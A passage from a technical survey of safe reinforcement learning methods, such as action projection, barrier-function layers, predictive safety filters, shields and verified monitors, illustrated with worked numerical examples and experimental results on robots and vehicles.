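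The formula enforces the limit on the predicted signal, so prediction errors can keep these results from establishing a hard limit on the true signal. If the true sensitivity in the worked example is (2.5, 1), the corrected action brings the signal to 1.16. A low average prediction error is not enough to prevent this. Dalal and colleagues found that data from episodes with one constant action gave more accurate predictions but a worse safety layer than data with a new random action at every step. Brahmanage and colleagues also used a learned linear model in their two spaceship tasks, and some violations remained after projection.

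The model also predicts only one step ahead. A spaceship's thrust changes its speed first and its position later, so a correction at the wall may come too late. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limits slightly inside the walls, by 5% of the corridor's width in one task. That margin was large enough in their tests, but they did not prove that a permitted action always exists.

### A quadratic program inside the network

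A quadratic program minimises a squared distance, or a similar quadratic function, under linear constraints. It can handle any number of limits at once, including those of the motors. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, built a solver for such programs into the last layer of a policy network. The layer computes

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ga\le h,$$

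where the matrix $G$ and the vector $h$ can change with the state.

They tested it on an industrial robot arm with six joints, whose action is the change in each joint angle over the next tenth of a second. Upper and lower limits on position, speed and torque gave 36 constraints, which the software generated largely from the manufacturer's description of the robot. Another 20 prevented collisions. When a part of the robot comes within a distance $d_M$ of an obstacle or another part, its distance $d$ must satisfy

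$$\dot d\ \ge\ -\xi\,\frac{d-d_m}{d_M-d_m},$$

where $d_m$ is the smallest acceptable distance and $\xi$ sets the highest approach speed. If $\xi$ is 0.3 metres per second and the two distances are 5 and 25 centimetres, the arm may approach at 0.15 metres per second when it is 15 centimetres away. At 5 centimetres it may not come any closer, and at 3 it has to back away.

In simulation, the policy without the layer learned to reach targets but not to avoid collisions reliably. With the layer, no collisions occurred in 7,000 training episodes under any of three ways of updating the policy. On the real arm, the unconstrained policy knocked over a balloon on the way to its target, while a constrained one went around it. The researchers then trained a policy on a simpler reaching task from scratch on the real arm, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm did not touch the cake in six hours.

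The real-world tests covered one arm and a few arrangements of objects, with a camera locating the obstacles. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints are only as reliable as the perception system. The program can enforce its 56 inequalities exactly and still allow a collision if the camera gives the wrong position.

### Barrier functions with an uncertain model

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use a barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region, and add a margin for errors in the model. Their program is

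$$\min_{a,\varepsilon}\ \lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert+K\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline h(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s)-\varepsilon,$$

together with the limits of the motors. Here $\underline h(s,a)$ is a cautious estimate of $h$ at the next step, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance to the edge that the system may use up in one step. The slack $\varepsilon$ measures any shortfall, and $K$ is so large that the program uses slack only when it has no other choice.

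Suppose a cart must stay at least 10 metres from a wall and is now 20 metres away, so $h=10$. With $\eta=0.4$ and steps of half a second, $h$ must still be at least 6 at the next step. The cart may advance at most 4 metres, so its speed limit is 8 metres per second. If the predicted position could be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the limit falls to 7 metres per second.

The cautious estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both a value and its uncertainty. It learns the difference between a rough model of the system and the observed behaviour. A margin of two standard deviations corresponds to 95% confidence, so the guarantee is probabilistic unless the model is exact. The safety proof holds only if the margin covers the error at every step of a run. If each step independently had a 5% chance of an error larger than the margin, only 0.6% of 100-step runs would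 stay within it throughout. A designer therefore has to choose a wider margin that covers the whole run.

Cheng and colleagues tested the program with DDPG and with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a predecessor of PPO. In one task, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. With the program, it never left this range during training, even though the rough model overestimated both its mass and its length by 40%. Both algorithms violated the limit severely without the program. The other task was to control the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and keep gaps of at least 2 metres. No violations occurred with the program, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. The program kept the car safe even with DDPG, which never learned to drive well in this task.

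As Cheng and colleagues note, the method needs a valid safe set from the start.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. At each step it looks for a whole sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal and ends somewhere safe:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-\mu(s)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s,\ \ x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\ \ x_k\in S_s,\ \ x_N\in S_f.$$

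Here $f$ is the model, $S_s$ contains the safe states, and each $u_k$ must be within the motors' limits. The final set $S_f$ is a small control invariant set with a known controller, such as the set of states in which a car is standing still. The system executes only $u_0$ and then plans again.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, must be able to stop within 50 metres, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The car would cover 10.3 metres and reach 21 metres per second, and full braking would then take another 36.8 metres. The total is 47 metres, so the filter accepts the action. At the next step 39.8 metres are left, and the policy proposes the same acceleration. The car would now need 51 metres to stop. The nearest action that still lets the car stop in time is to brake at 4.2 metres per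 second squared, so the filter executes that instead.

If the solver fails or runs out of time, the car can follow the rest of its last valid plan, which is to brake fully. When the model is exact, a solution exists at every step because the old plan without its first action, followed by one action of the final controller, is a valid new plan. With an inexact model, the plan needs margins for every disturbance and prediction error.

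*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) develops such a filter for reinforcement learning. It uses a model learned from data, with uncertainty that depends on the state and action. Any learning algorithm can propose the actions. However, the solver has to choose $N$ actions instead of one, and for nonlinear systems the problem is generally not convex, so the solver may miss the nearest solution or fail to find any.

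### Hard-constraint layers with a fixed backup

Yun and colleagues replace the search for a plan with the learned backup policy, which they simulate from each state. Because this policy is fixed, the only unknown is the current action, and the constraints are linear in that action for the systems they consider. The projection is therefore a quadratic program, which they build into the policy as a layer based on HardNet, a network design with hard limits on its outputs.

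For a simulated quadrotor under a ceiling, the program has 110 inequalities. 101 of them constrain the height at moments 0.02 seconds apart over the next two seconds, one requires the simulated flight to end in the safe final region, and eight limit the four controls. The backup policy's own action satisfies all 110 in any state from which that policy can recover.

A network that can approximate every continuous policy can still approximate every continuous policy that meets the constraints after the projection layer is added. Projection never moves two points further apart, so if the network's output is within some distance of a permitted action, the projected output is at least as close to that action.

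In the main test, the quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above the ceiling. The table gives the typical position error over ten trained policies and the share of 10,000 test flights that stayed below the ceiling.

| Method | Position error (m) | Safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a small penalty | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| SAC with a large penalty | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Filter with a hand-designed barrier function | 3.71 | 100% |
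| Switching to a backup policy | 1.99 | 100% |
| Projection layer, hand-designed backup | 1.34 | 100% |
| Projection layer, learned backup | 0.59 | 100% |

The last two rows differ because of their backup policies. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant test states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, so the policy it protected could fly closer to the ceiling.

When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, none of the flights were safe. The guarantee therefore holds only when the network runs with the layer. Adding the layer only after training also made every flight safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse than when the policy had trained with it.

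### Mixed discrete and continuous actions

A factory controller may decide which robot does each job and how fast the robot moves. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two choices of robot. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the projection into two steps. The policy outputs a list of numbers, which the software converts into a proposed trajectory and a score for each pairing of a job with a robot. First, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the permitted assignment with the highest total score. A quadratic program then finds the nearest permitted trajectory for that assignment.

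Suppose job A scores 5 on robot 1 and 4 on robot 2, while job B scores 4 on robot 1 and 1 on robot 2. Assigning A to robot 1 gives the highest single score but leaves B with robot 2, for a total of 6. Assigning A to robot 2 and B to robot 1 totals 8, so the algorithm chooses this assignment.

Every action that comes out of both steps meets the constraints. The proof assumes that every state has a permitted action and that the quadratic program has a solution for the chosen assignment. The designer has to ensure the second assumption holds separately, because an assignment can obey all the scheduling rules and still leave no permitted trajectory.

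In simulated gearbox assembly, Wan and colleagues compared this projection with masking, using the same learning algorithm. The return combines time and energy, and values closer to zero are better. With 10 jobs and 3 robots, the returns were −9.9 for projection and −10.5 for masking. With 100 jobs and 5 robots, they were −31.9 and −67.2. Projection produced no violations in training. In a trial at an elevator-door factory, the learned schedule finished an order in 132 seconds, compared with 179 under the existing rules, and used 43% less energy. The trial shows that the method can run in a real factory, but an order of only five workpieces is weak evidence of the typical saving.

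The constraints on the trajectory have to be linear. Wan and colleagues expect that more complex ones, such as avoiding collisions between several robots, could take much more computation.

### Projections that a network learns

When the constraints have no convenient formula, a program may still be able to check whether an action is permitted. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (Hochuli, Miele and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check for a policy that draws networks, such as road grids, piece by piece. No two lines may cross, and lengths and angles must stay within limits. The policy chooses where to add a piece and what kind to add, then proposes numbers $\xi$ that determine its lengths and angles.

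An evolutionary search looks for permitted values close to a forbidden proposal and succeeds in 70 to 90% of cases. A neural network learns from these corrections and outputs a scale $s_\psi$ and a shift $t_\psi$ for the current drawing, which give the values

$$\theta=\tanh(s_\psi\,\xi+t_\psi),$$

where the multiplication is component by component. With the learned correction and the search, there were only a fifteenth as many violations as without them.

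This map can't guarantee a permitted action. The policy draws $\xi$ from a Gaussian, which has no upper or lower limit, so every value of $\theta$ between −1 and 1 remains possible. The network can only make forbidden values less likely. The hard limit comes from the check, which rejects any forbidden action and leaves the drawing unchanged. All the finished drawings in the four benchmark tasks met their constraints. The same approach would not work for a car at speed, because the car keeps moving after the check rejects a command.

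### When no action satisfies the program

A projection has no solution if the permitted set is empty. Suppose the cart is 20 metres from the wall, where the speed limit is 7 metres per second, but it can't slow below 9 within the next half second. The program of Cheng and colleagues then uses its slack. At 9 metres per second the cart advances 4.5 metres, and after allowing for the error margin, $h$ could fall to 5. That is 1 short of the required 6, so the slack is 1.

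If the slack never exceeds some value $\varepsilon$, both inside the safe region and slightly outside it, the system provably stays where $h\ge-\varepsilon/\eta$. In the example, the cart could come up to 2.5 metres too close to the wall. The software always returns an action and the violation has a known maximum, but the original limit is no longer hard. A designer who can calculate this maximum in advance could move the limit 2.5 metres further from the wall, provided the calculation still holds for the new limit.

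Predictive filters have the same weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small differences between the model and the real system can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it allows constraint violations. Its plans steer the system back towards states where the original filter works. They prove that the system recovers and demonstrate this in numerical examples. The recovery limits the damage from a model error but can't undo a collision.

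Yun and colleagues' approach ensures that the set of permitted actions is never empty, as long as the model is exact and the run starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. If a gust pushes the real quadrotor out of these states, the proof no longer applies, so the quadrotor would still need a recovery method.

### Numerical error and computing time

Projection puts a corrected action on the edge of the permitted set, where a tiny error can break the limit. Solvers can introduce such errors because they stop once an answer is close enough. Yun and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.0005 for the quadrotor and at most 30 iterations. OptLayer always runs 10 iterations because its programs typically converge in about 5, but 10 may be too few to solve an unusually difficult program accurately.

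The remedy is to give the solver a slightly stricter limit. In the worked example for the linear safety model, aiming for 0.999 instead of 1 changes the executed action only slightly, from (0.32, 0.16) to about (0.3196, 0.1598). The software can also test the solver's answer against the original inequalities before executing it. If the answer fails, the software can use the backup policy's action or the next action of a stored plan.

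Computing time varies widely between methods. Dalal and colleagues' formula takes a few multiplications. In the robot-arm simulation, OptLayer added 4 milliseconds to each 60-millisecond step. Yun and colleagues' projection layer took 0.62 milliseconds per quadrotor decision on a graphics processor. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the time rose only to 0.82 milliseconds. Training took much longer, nearly 13 hours for the quadrotor with one limit, partly because the learning updates also pass through the solver.

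If the permitted set is available as a list of inequalities, the software can first check the proposed action against them and run the solver only if the action violates one. This saves time on average but not in the worst case, which is the case that matters for a controller with a deadline. Such a controller needs a limit on the solver's running time and a stored action to use when the time runs out.

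### Drifting to the edge

Because projection changes a proposal as little as possible, a bad policy can push the system to the edge of the safe region and hold it there. Suppose the model is exact and the policy always proposes driving the cart towards the wall at 20 metres per second. With $\eta=0.4$, the speed limit is 8 metres per second at the first step, 4.8 at the second and 2.9 at the third. Each corrected action is safe but shrinks the permitted set for the next step.

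Drifting to the edge of the safe set does little harm to a cart that can stop instantly. A car at the edge has only full braking left, so a slightly wet road could leave it with no permitted action. Cheng and colleagues saw this drift in their pendulum experiment. Under the untrained policy, the pendulum leaned near the edge of the safe region for the whole episode, while the program applied just enough torque to keep it from going further.

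A smaller $\eta$ makes the corrections begin earlier. With $\eta=0.1$, the cart's first speed limit is 2 metres per second, and after three steps it still has 7.3 metres to spare, compared with 2.2 metres for the larger $\eta$. However, the cart also approaches the wall more slowly when the policy has a good reason to go near it. Placing the limit inside the true edge, as Dalal and colleagues did, also leaves room for errors.

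Training can remove the need for corrections if the policy learns to stay away from the constraint boundary. By the end of training in Cheng and colleagues' pendulum task, the policy brought the pendulum upright quickly without correction. In the spaceship corridor, corrections became less frequent as the policy learned to avoid the walls.

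## Shields and fallback controllers

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields that derive the permitted actions from a written specification and can handle rules about the order and timing of events. The paper illustrates them with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Frequent switching wears out the tank's inlet valve, so the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Whether a controller may close the valve therefore depends on both the water level and when the valve opened.

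### From a specification to permitted actions

The designer first writes the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the tank's specification is

$$G(\text{level}>0)\wedge G(\text{level}<100)\wedge G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\to(XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

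plus the mirror image of the last rule for opening. The last rule means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

Software translates the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them, which records as much of the past as the rules depend on. For the valve, the automaton only has to record the current setting and how long the valve has had it (one second, two seconds, or at least three). A step that breaks a rule leads to an error state. The method covers safety specifications, whose violations always happen at a definite moment. "The tank must eventually be full" is not a safety specification, because however long the tank has gone without being full, it could still fill later.

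The designer also supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that describes what the environment could do. For the tank, it specifies an inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero otherwise, and an outflow that is always between 0 and 1 litres per second. The abstraction can leave out the heater's energy use, which the policy has to learn, but it must include every way the real water level could change.

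The software combines the two automata into a game in which the environment picks the flows and the controller picks the valve setting. The controller loses if the game reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states: 600 that each combine a valve history with a water level, the error state, and one for behaviour that the abstraction rules out. Reaching that last state counts as a win for the controller, because the shield gives no guarantee when the abstraction is wrong.

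The software solves the game by working backwards from the error state, repeatedly marking a state as lost if every available action could lead to a lost state. For example, a level of 98 litres is lost if the valve must stay open for one more second, because an inflow of 2 litres with no outflow would bring the level to 100. A level of 96 litres with two compulsory seconds left is also lost, because it could lead to that state. Opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the tank to 96 with two seconds left, so the shield forbids it, even though the overflow is still three seconds away. The shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres, since the level could then rise only to 99. The valve may close only if the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 could drain out before it can reopen.

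The states that remain unmarked are the winning states. They form a control invariant set in which each state includes the recorded valve history. The permitted actions are those that lead to another winning state whatever the environment does.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids no more than the abstraction requires. After any forbidden action, some environment that fits the abstraction could cause a violation whatever the learner did next. More precise knowledge of the environment therefore gives the learner more freedom. For example, if the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the valve could safely open at 95 litres.

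### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses, which amounts to masking. It can also check the action the policy has chosen and replace it if necessary. Checking afterward works even with a finished policy whose internals nobody can change, whereas a list helps only if the policy can take it into account.

The basic correcting shield replaces a forbidden action with an arbitrary permitted one that the designer fixes in advance. This makes no difference for a valve with two settings, but a car with eight possible headings might turn the wrong way. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the policy output a ranking of actions, such as north, east, west. The shield executes the first permitted action in the ranking and substitutes another only if none of them is permitted. If the policy ranks every action, the result is the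 same as masking the forbidden actions and taking the highest-ranked one that remains.

As with rescaling, the learner generally needs to observe everything that determines the limits, which here includes the shield's state. At 95 litres with the valve open, for example, the controller may close the valve if it has been open for three seconds but not for only one. The learner does not need to observe the shield's state separately when the rules and the abstraction depend only on what it already observes.

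When the learner observes the states of both the environment and the shield, the two together form an ordinary decision problem, so existing convergence guarantees still apply. For a correcting shield, the guarantees also require that the probabilities of choosing each replacement action do not change over time.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four domains. Two were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. In the smaller one it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps, and in the larger one it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger. Only unshielded learners received negative rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty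 when the shield corrected it found the best path.

In the second domain, a DQN policy steered a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training. In the tank, all the learners found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

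The fourth domain was the Atari game Seaquest. The specification required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface without divers while it had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. The policy's only input was the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to measure such quantities.

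These results are consistent with the safety proof, but they are weaker evidence that shields speed up learning in general, because the tasks were small and the abstraction described the grid worlds exactly.

### Random actions and fallback controllers

The replacement action can also come from outside the game. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish between choosing a permitted action at random and handing control to a fail-safe controller.

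Drawing a random action requires a way to sample from the permitted set. Behind the lorry, where speeds up to 18 metres per second are permitted, a proposed speed of 27 is replaced by a random one that averages 9. This makes the learner explore the whole permitted set, including speeds it would not otherwise have tried. But if the trained policy still proposes forbidden speeds, the car will drive erratically.

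A fallback controller needs only a way to check the proposed action and one action that is certain to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when computing the set of permitted actions takes too long. The learner then repeatedly gets the same response, such as full braking. However, the fallback can move the system well away from danger, whereas projection may leave it at the edge of the safe region. Krasowski and colleagues cite an argument by Fisac and colleagues that this makes the fallback perform better than projection in uncertain real environments.

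Krasowski and colleagues also describe a compromise by Shao and colleagues. When an action fails the check, their software samples several new actions near it and executes the nearest one that passes. It uses the fallback only if none passes.

### Model predictive shielding

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over early enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a shield that checks each proposed action by simulating it for one step and then simulating the fallback for up to $N$ steps. The shield accepts the action if the simulated system reaches, without leaving the safe states, a state where the fallback can provably keep it safe forever. Otherwise it executes the fallback's action.

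The safety proof is again by induction. An accepted action leads to a state from which the fallback can recover, and after a rejection the fallback takes the first step of a recovery known to work. The run must start in a recoverable state, and Bastani assumes the system is deterministic and the designer knows its dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to random dynamics.

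In the earlier example of a predictive safety filter, a car at 21 metres per second has 39.8 metres to stop, and the filter replaces a proposal to accelerate with braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. Model predictive shielding can only choose between the proposal and the fallback, so it brakes at the full 6 metres per second squared. If the policy keeps proposing the same acceleration, the shield rejects it until the car has slowed to 3 metres per second. However, the shield doesn't have to search for a new plan. Each decision takes one simulation of at most $N$ steps, and if time runs out, the software can reject the proposal without losing the guarantee.

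A short simulation makes the shield more cautious. The car can stop within two seconds only from 12 metres per second or less, so a shield that simulated just two seconds ahead would reject every proposed action that left the car moving faster than that, even on an empty road.

Bastani builds the fallback from a recovery policy, which is meant to bring the system to rest, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. Without the recovery policy, the robot could never leave its resting point. The recovery policy can be trained with reinforcement learning and needs no advance proof that it works. The simulation tests it at every step, so a poor recovery policy leads to more rejections but not to accidents. Yun and colleagues use a similar recovery test in their projection layer, as do Oh and colleagues in their simulated-car filter.

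The equilibrium policy needs a proof. This is easy for a parked car but harder for a pole balancing on a cart, which falls over at the slightest disturbance. Bastani uses a linear feedback controller for the pole and computes a region around the upright position where the controller provably keeps it up. The proof requires polynomial equations of motion. When the equations aren't polynomial, Bastani approximates them with polynomials, and the formal guarantee no longer holds.

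### Shields that allow a small risk

On a slippery floor, a robot might slide into a pit from almost any nearby square. A classical shield forbids every action that could lead to the pit with even a tiny probability, and this may leave the robot with nothing useful to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. Let $p(s,a)$ be the probability of a violation if the system takes action $a$ and then behaves as safely as possible. With a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their shield permits

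$$A(s)=\Big\{a:\ \delta\,p(s,a)\le\min_{b}\,p(s,b)\Big\}.$$

If $\delta=0.5$ and the safest action has a risk of 1%, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 2%. The safest action always qualifies, so the shield never blocks every action.

This rule does not limit the risk of a whole run, since the policy need not behave as safely as possible afterwards. An example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) could describe a delivery robot that passes three crossings. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of crashing or a detour with no risk. The third has an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one shortcut raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield with $\delta=0.5$ permits the shortcut at both crossings. Taking both raises the total risk to 27.1%. To keep every trip below 20%, the shield would have to record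 whether the robot took the first shortcut.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with memory, can in general keep every policy within a limit on total risk and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged. In their example, chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, and on each side it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes a crash. If the limit is 50%, a policy that crashes on only one side is acceptable, but one that crashes on both is not. When the robot is on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. A classical shield meets both requirements when the limit is zero.

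One approach builds shields that keep every policy within the limit but interfere with some acceptable policies. The shield initially permits only the safest actions. The software then considers choices from recorded runs and permits each one only if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would still meet the limit. An online version adds choices between episodes, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time but may permit it later. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee.

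The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy does not account for safety. Without a shield, the drone has a 24% risk of crashing. The additive shield permits only actions that raise the risk by at most a fixed amount.

| Shield | Risk with a limit of 5% | Choices allowed | Risk with a limit of 20% | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
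| Additive | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| From recorded runs | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Online | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The additive shield hardly differed from the classical shield at the lower limit and failed to enforce the higher limit. Heck and colleagues' shields met both limits, but their advantage was large only when the limit allowed risk.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guarantees a limit on the agent's risk if the designer knows the part of the dynamics that matters for safety. Its shield enlarges the learner's state and action spaces, which may slow learning.

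With all these shields, the software still enforces the permitted set at every step, so the limit on actions remains hard. The guarantee about states, however, becomes probabilistic, because the system can enter a forbidden state even if every executed action was permitted and the model is exact.

### Shields built on learned models

If the model is learned from data, the calculated risk may be wrong. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses models that give a range for each transition probability. Suppose an action has an estimated 0.5% to 1.5% risk of making the agent slip into a pit, and the limit is 1%. The shield rejects the action because it uses the highest risk in the range.

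This shield measures risk over a fixed number of future steps and does not count the risk that the system has already taken. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one. A run can therefore reach states where the intended limit on risk no longer holds.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that keeps the system inside a safe set with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ per step. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps.

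*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned model with the recovery test of model predictive shielding. Its shield accepts states from which the fallback controller recovers with high probability. The fallback still needs a region where it is certain to keep the system safe. When the shield checks every training step, the checks take up most of the training time.

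### The exponential growth of automata

Krasowski and colleagues object that the method of Alshiekh and colleagues works only for small, discrete state spaces, because the time to construct the automaton grows exponentially. They add that the time to check actions grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The number of states is a problem even in simple settings. Five robots on a floor with 100 squares can be in 10 billion combinations of positions, and each package that may or may not have been collected doubles the number of states.

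One reply is that a shield needs to model only what is relevant to safety. Jansen and colleagues demonstrated this in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. The full model of one maze has about $10^{50}$ states. The dots affect the score but not the danger, and leaving them out reduces the model to about $10^{12}$ states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the scalability of shielded learning to such reduced models.

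Jansen and colleagues reduced the calculation further by looking only ten steps ahead and treating each position separately. Each model then had about a million states. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. Constructing the shield took about 10 minutes for the smallest maze and 5.5 hours for the largest. The table shows the results over 300 training episodes.

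| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Even in the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues attribute the lack of wins to the ten-step limit, which is too short to prevent several ghosts from surrounding the player. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed. If a ghost stands at each end of a corridor, the player is trapped, but each calculation can still give a low risk because the player could escape from either ghost alone.

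A shield can also be local, covering only the places where accidents are likely. In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where forklifts crowd together. The share of successful runs rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings added little. A local shield saves computing time but offers no protection elsewhere.

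Another option is to compute the shield while the system runs, as in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020). Heck and colleagues describe an online approach that evaluates actions over a limited number of future steps, so it doesn't need to cover all states. Model predictive shielding simulates only one future per decision. It can also handle obstacles in new positions, whereas a shield computed in advance must include all possible positions in its state.

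Newer probabilistic shields can handle fairly large models if the models fit in memory. The largest drone model that Heck and colleagues tested had about 87,000 states. On that model, their online shield checked about 900 actions per second, compared with 2,200 for the classical shield, and the initial risk calculation took less than a second.

Partial observation brings back the exponential growth. If a robot can't tell exactly where it is, the shield has to track the set of all states the robot could be in, just as when observations arrive late. Ten possible positions give 1,023 such sets, and twenty give more than a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by dividing the shield into connected parts and limiting the size of the sets in each part.

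When the specification changes, a shield that stores the risk of every action can apply a new risk limit immediately, but a new definition of danger requires recalculating the risks. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses specifications with adjustable parameters. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes repairing the specification so that the system can still make progress on its task.

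### Monitors with a proof

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many continuous states without listing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes the system in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that control physical processes. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the safety proof, and the tool ModelPlex converts the proved model into a formula that software can evaluate before each action.

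Their example is a car that follows another. Let $x$ be the gap and $v$ its rate of change, which is negative when the gap is closing. The follower can accelerate towards the leader at a relative rate $B$ or away from it at a relative rate $A$, and it makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds. Accelerating away is always permitted. Accelerating towards the leader is permitted only if

$$x+vT-\frac{BT^2}{2}-\frac{(v-BT)^2}{2A}\ \ge\ 0.$$

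The first three terms give the gap after $T$ seconds, and the last gives the distance the follower then needs to stop closing in. Suppose the gap is 20 metres, $A$ is 4, $B$ is 2 and $T$ is 1 second. If the gap is closing at 7 metres per second, 12 metres will remain and the follower will need 10.1, so the monitor permits the action. At 8 metres per second, 11 metres will remain and the follower will need 12.5, so the monitor forbids it.

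Fulton and Platzer trained Q-learning policies with and without the monitor and tested them from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the policy trained without the monitor crashed from 10,492 states, while the one trained with it never crashed. But neither policy had learned to drive well. The policy trained with the monitor followed the leader properly from only 473 states and fell too far behind from the other 12,375, while the policy trained without it followed properly from 72.

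The proof applies only while the model is accurate. If a second monitor detects that an observed transition contradicts the model, Fulton and Platzer remove the hard limit and let the learner choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. When they added random disturbances that shortened the gap in 5% of steps, the policies trained with the monitor crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states.

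When there are several candidate models, the method in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) permits an action only if it passes the monitors of all plausible models, and discards any model whose predictions are wrong. If one model assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared and another at 6, a car has to keep the larger gap until it has ruled out the model with weaker braking. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes changing the model, the controller and the safety proof together, so that the new model also has a valid proof.

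*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a way to check whether a finished network still needs a monitor. The check looks for any state in the proved safe region where the network's action would violate the monitor. If there is none, the car can drive without a monitor for its actions, provided the model is accurate.

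## How a policy learns when its actions are corrected

The car's policy proposes 27 metres per second behind the lorry, but the software executes 18. The reward and the next state result from driving at 18, while the network's output was 27. Masking avoids this mismatch because the policy can choose only permitted actions. Projection and replacement create it at every correction, so the designer has to decide which action the policy should learn from.

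### Four ways to record a corrected step

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of training record. Suppose driving at 18 earned a reward of 1, and the designer deducts a correction penalty of 0.5. With $s$ and $s'$ as the states before and after, the records are:

| Record | What the learner stores |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | $(s, 27, 1, s')$ |
| Proposed action with penalty | $(s, 27, 0.5, s')$ |
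| Executed action | $(s, 18, 1, s')$ |
| Both | $(s, 27, 0.5, s')$ and $(s, 18, 1, s')$ |

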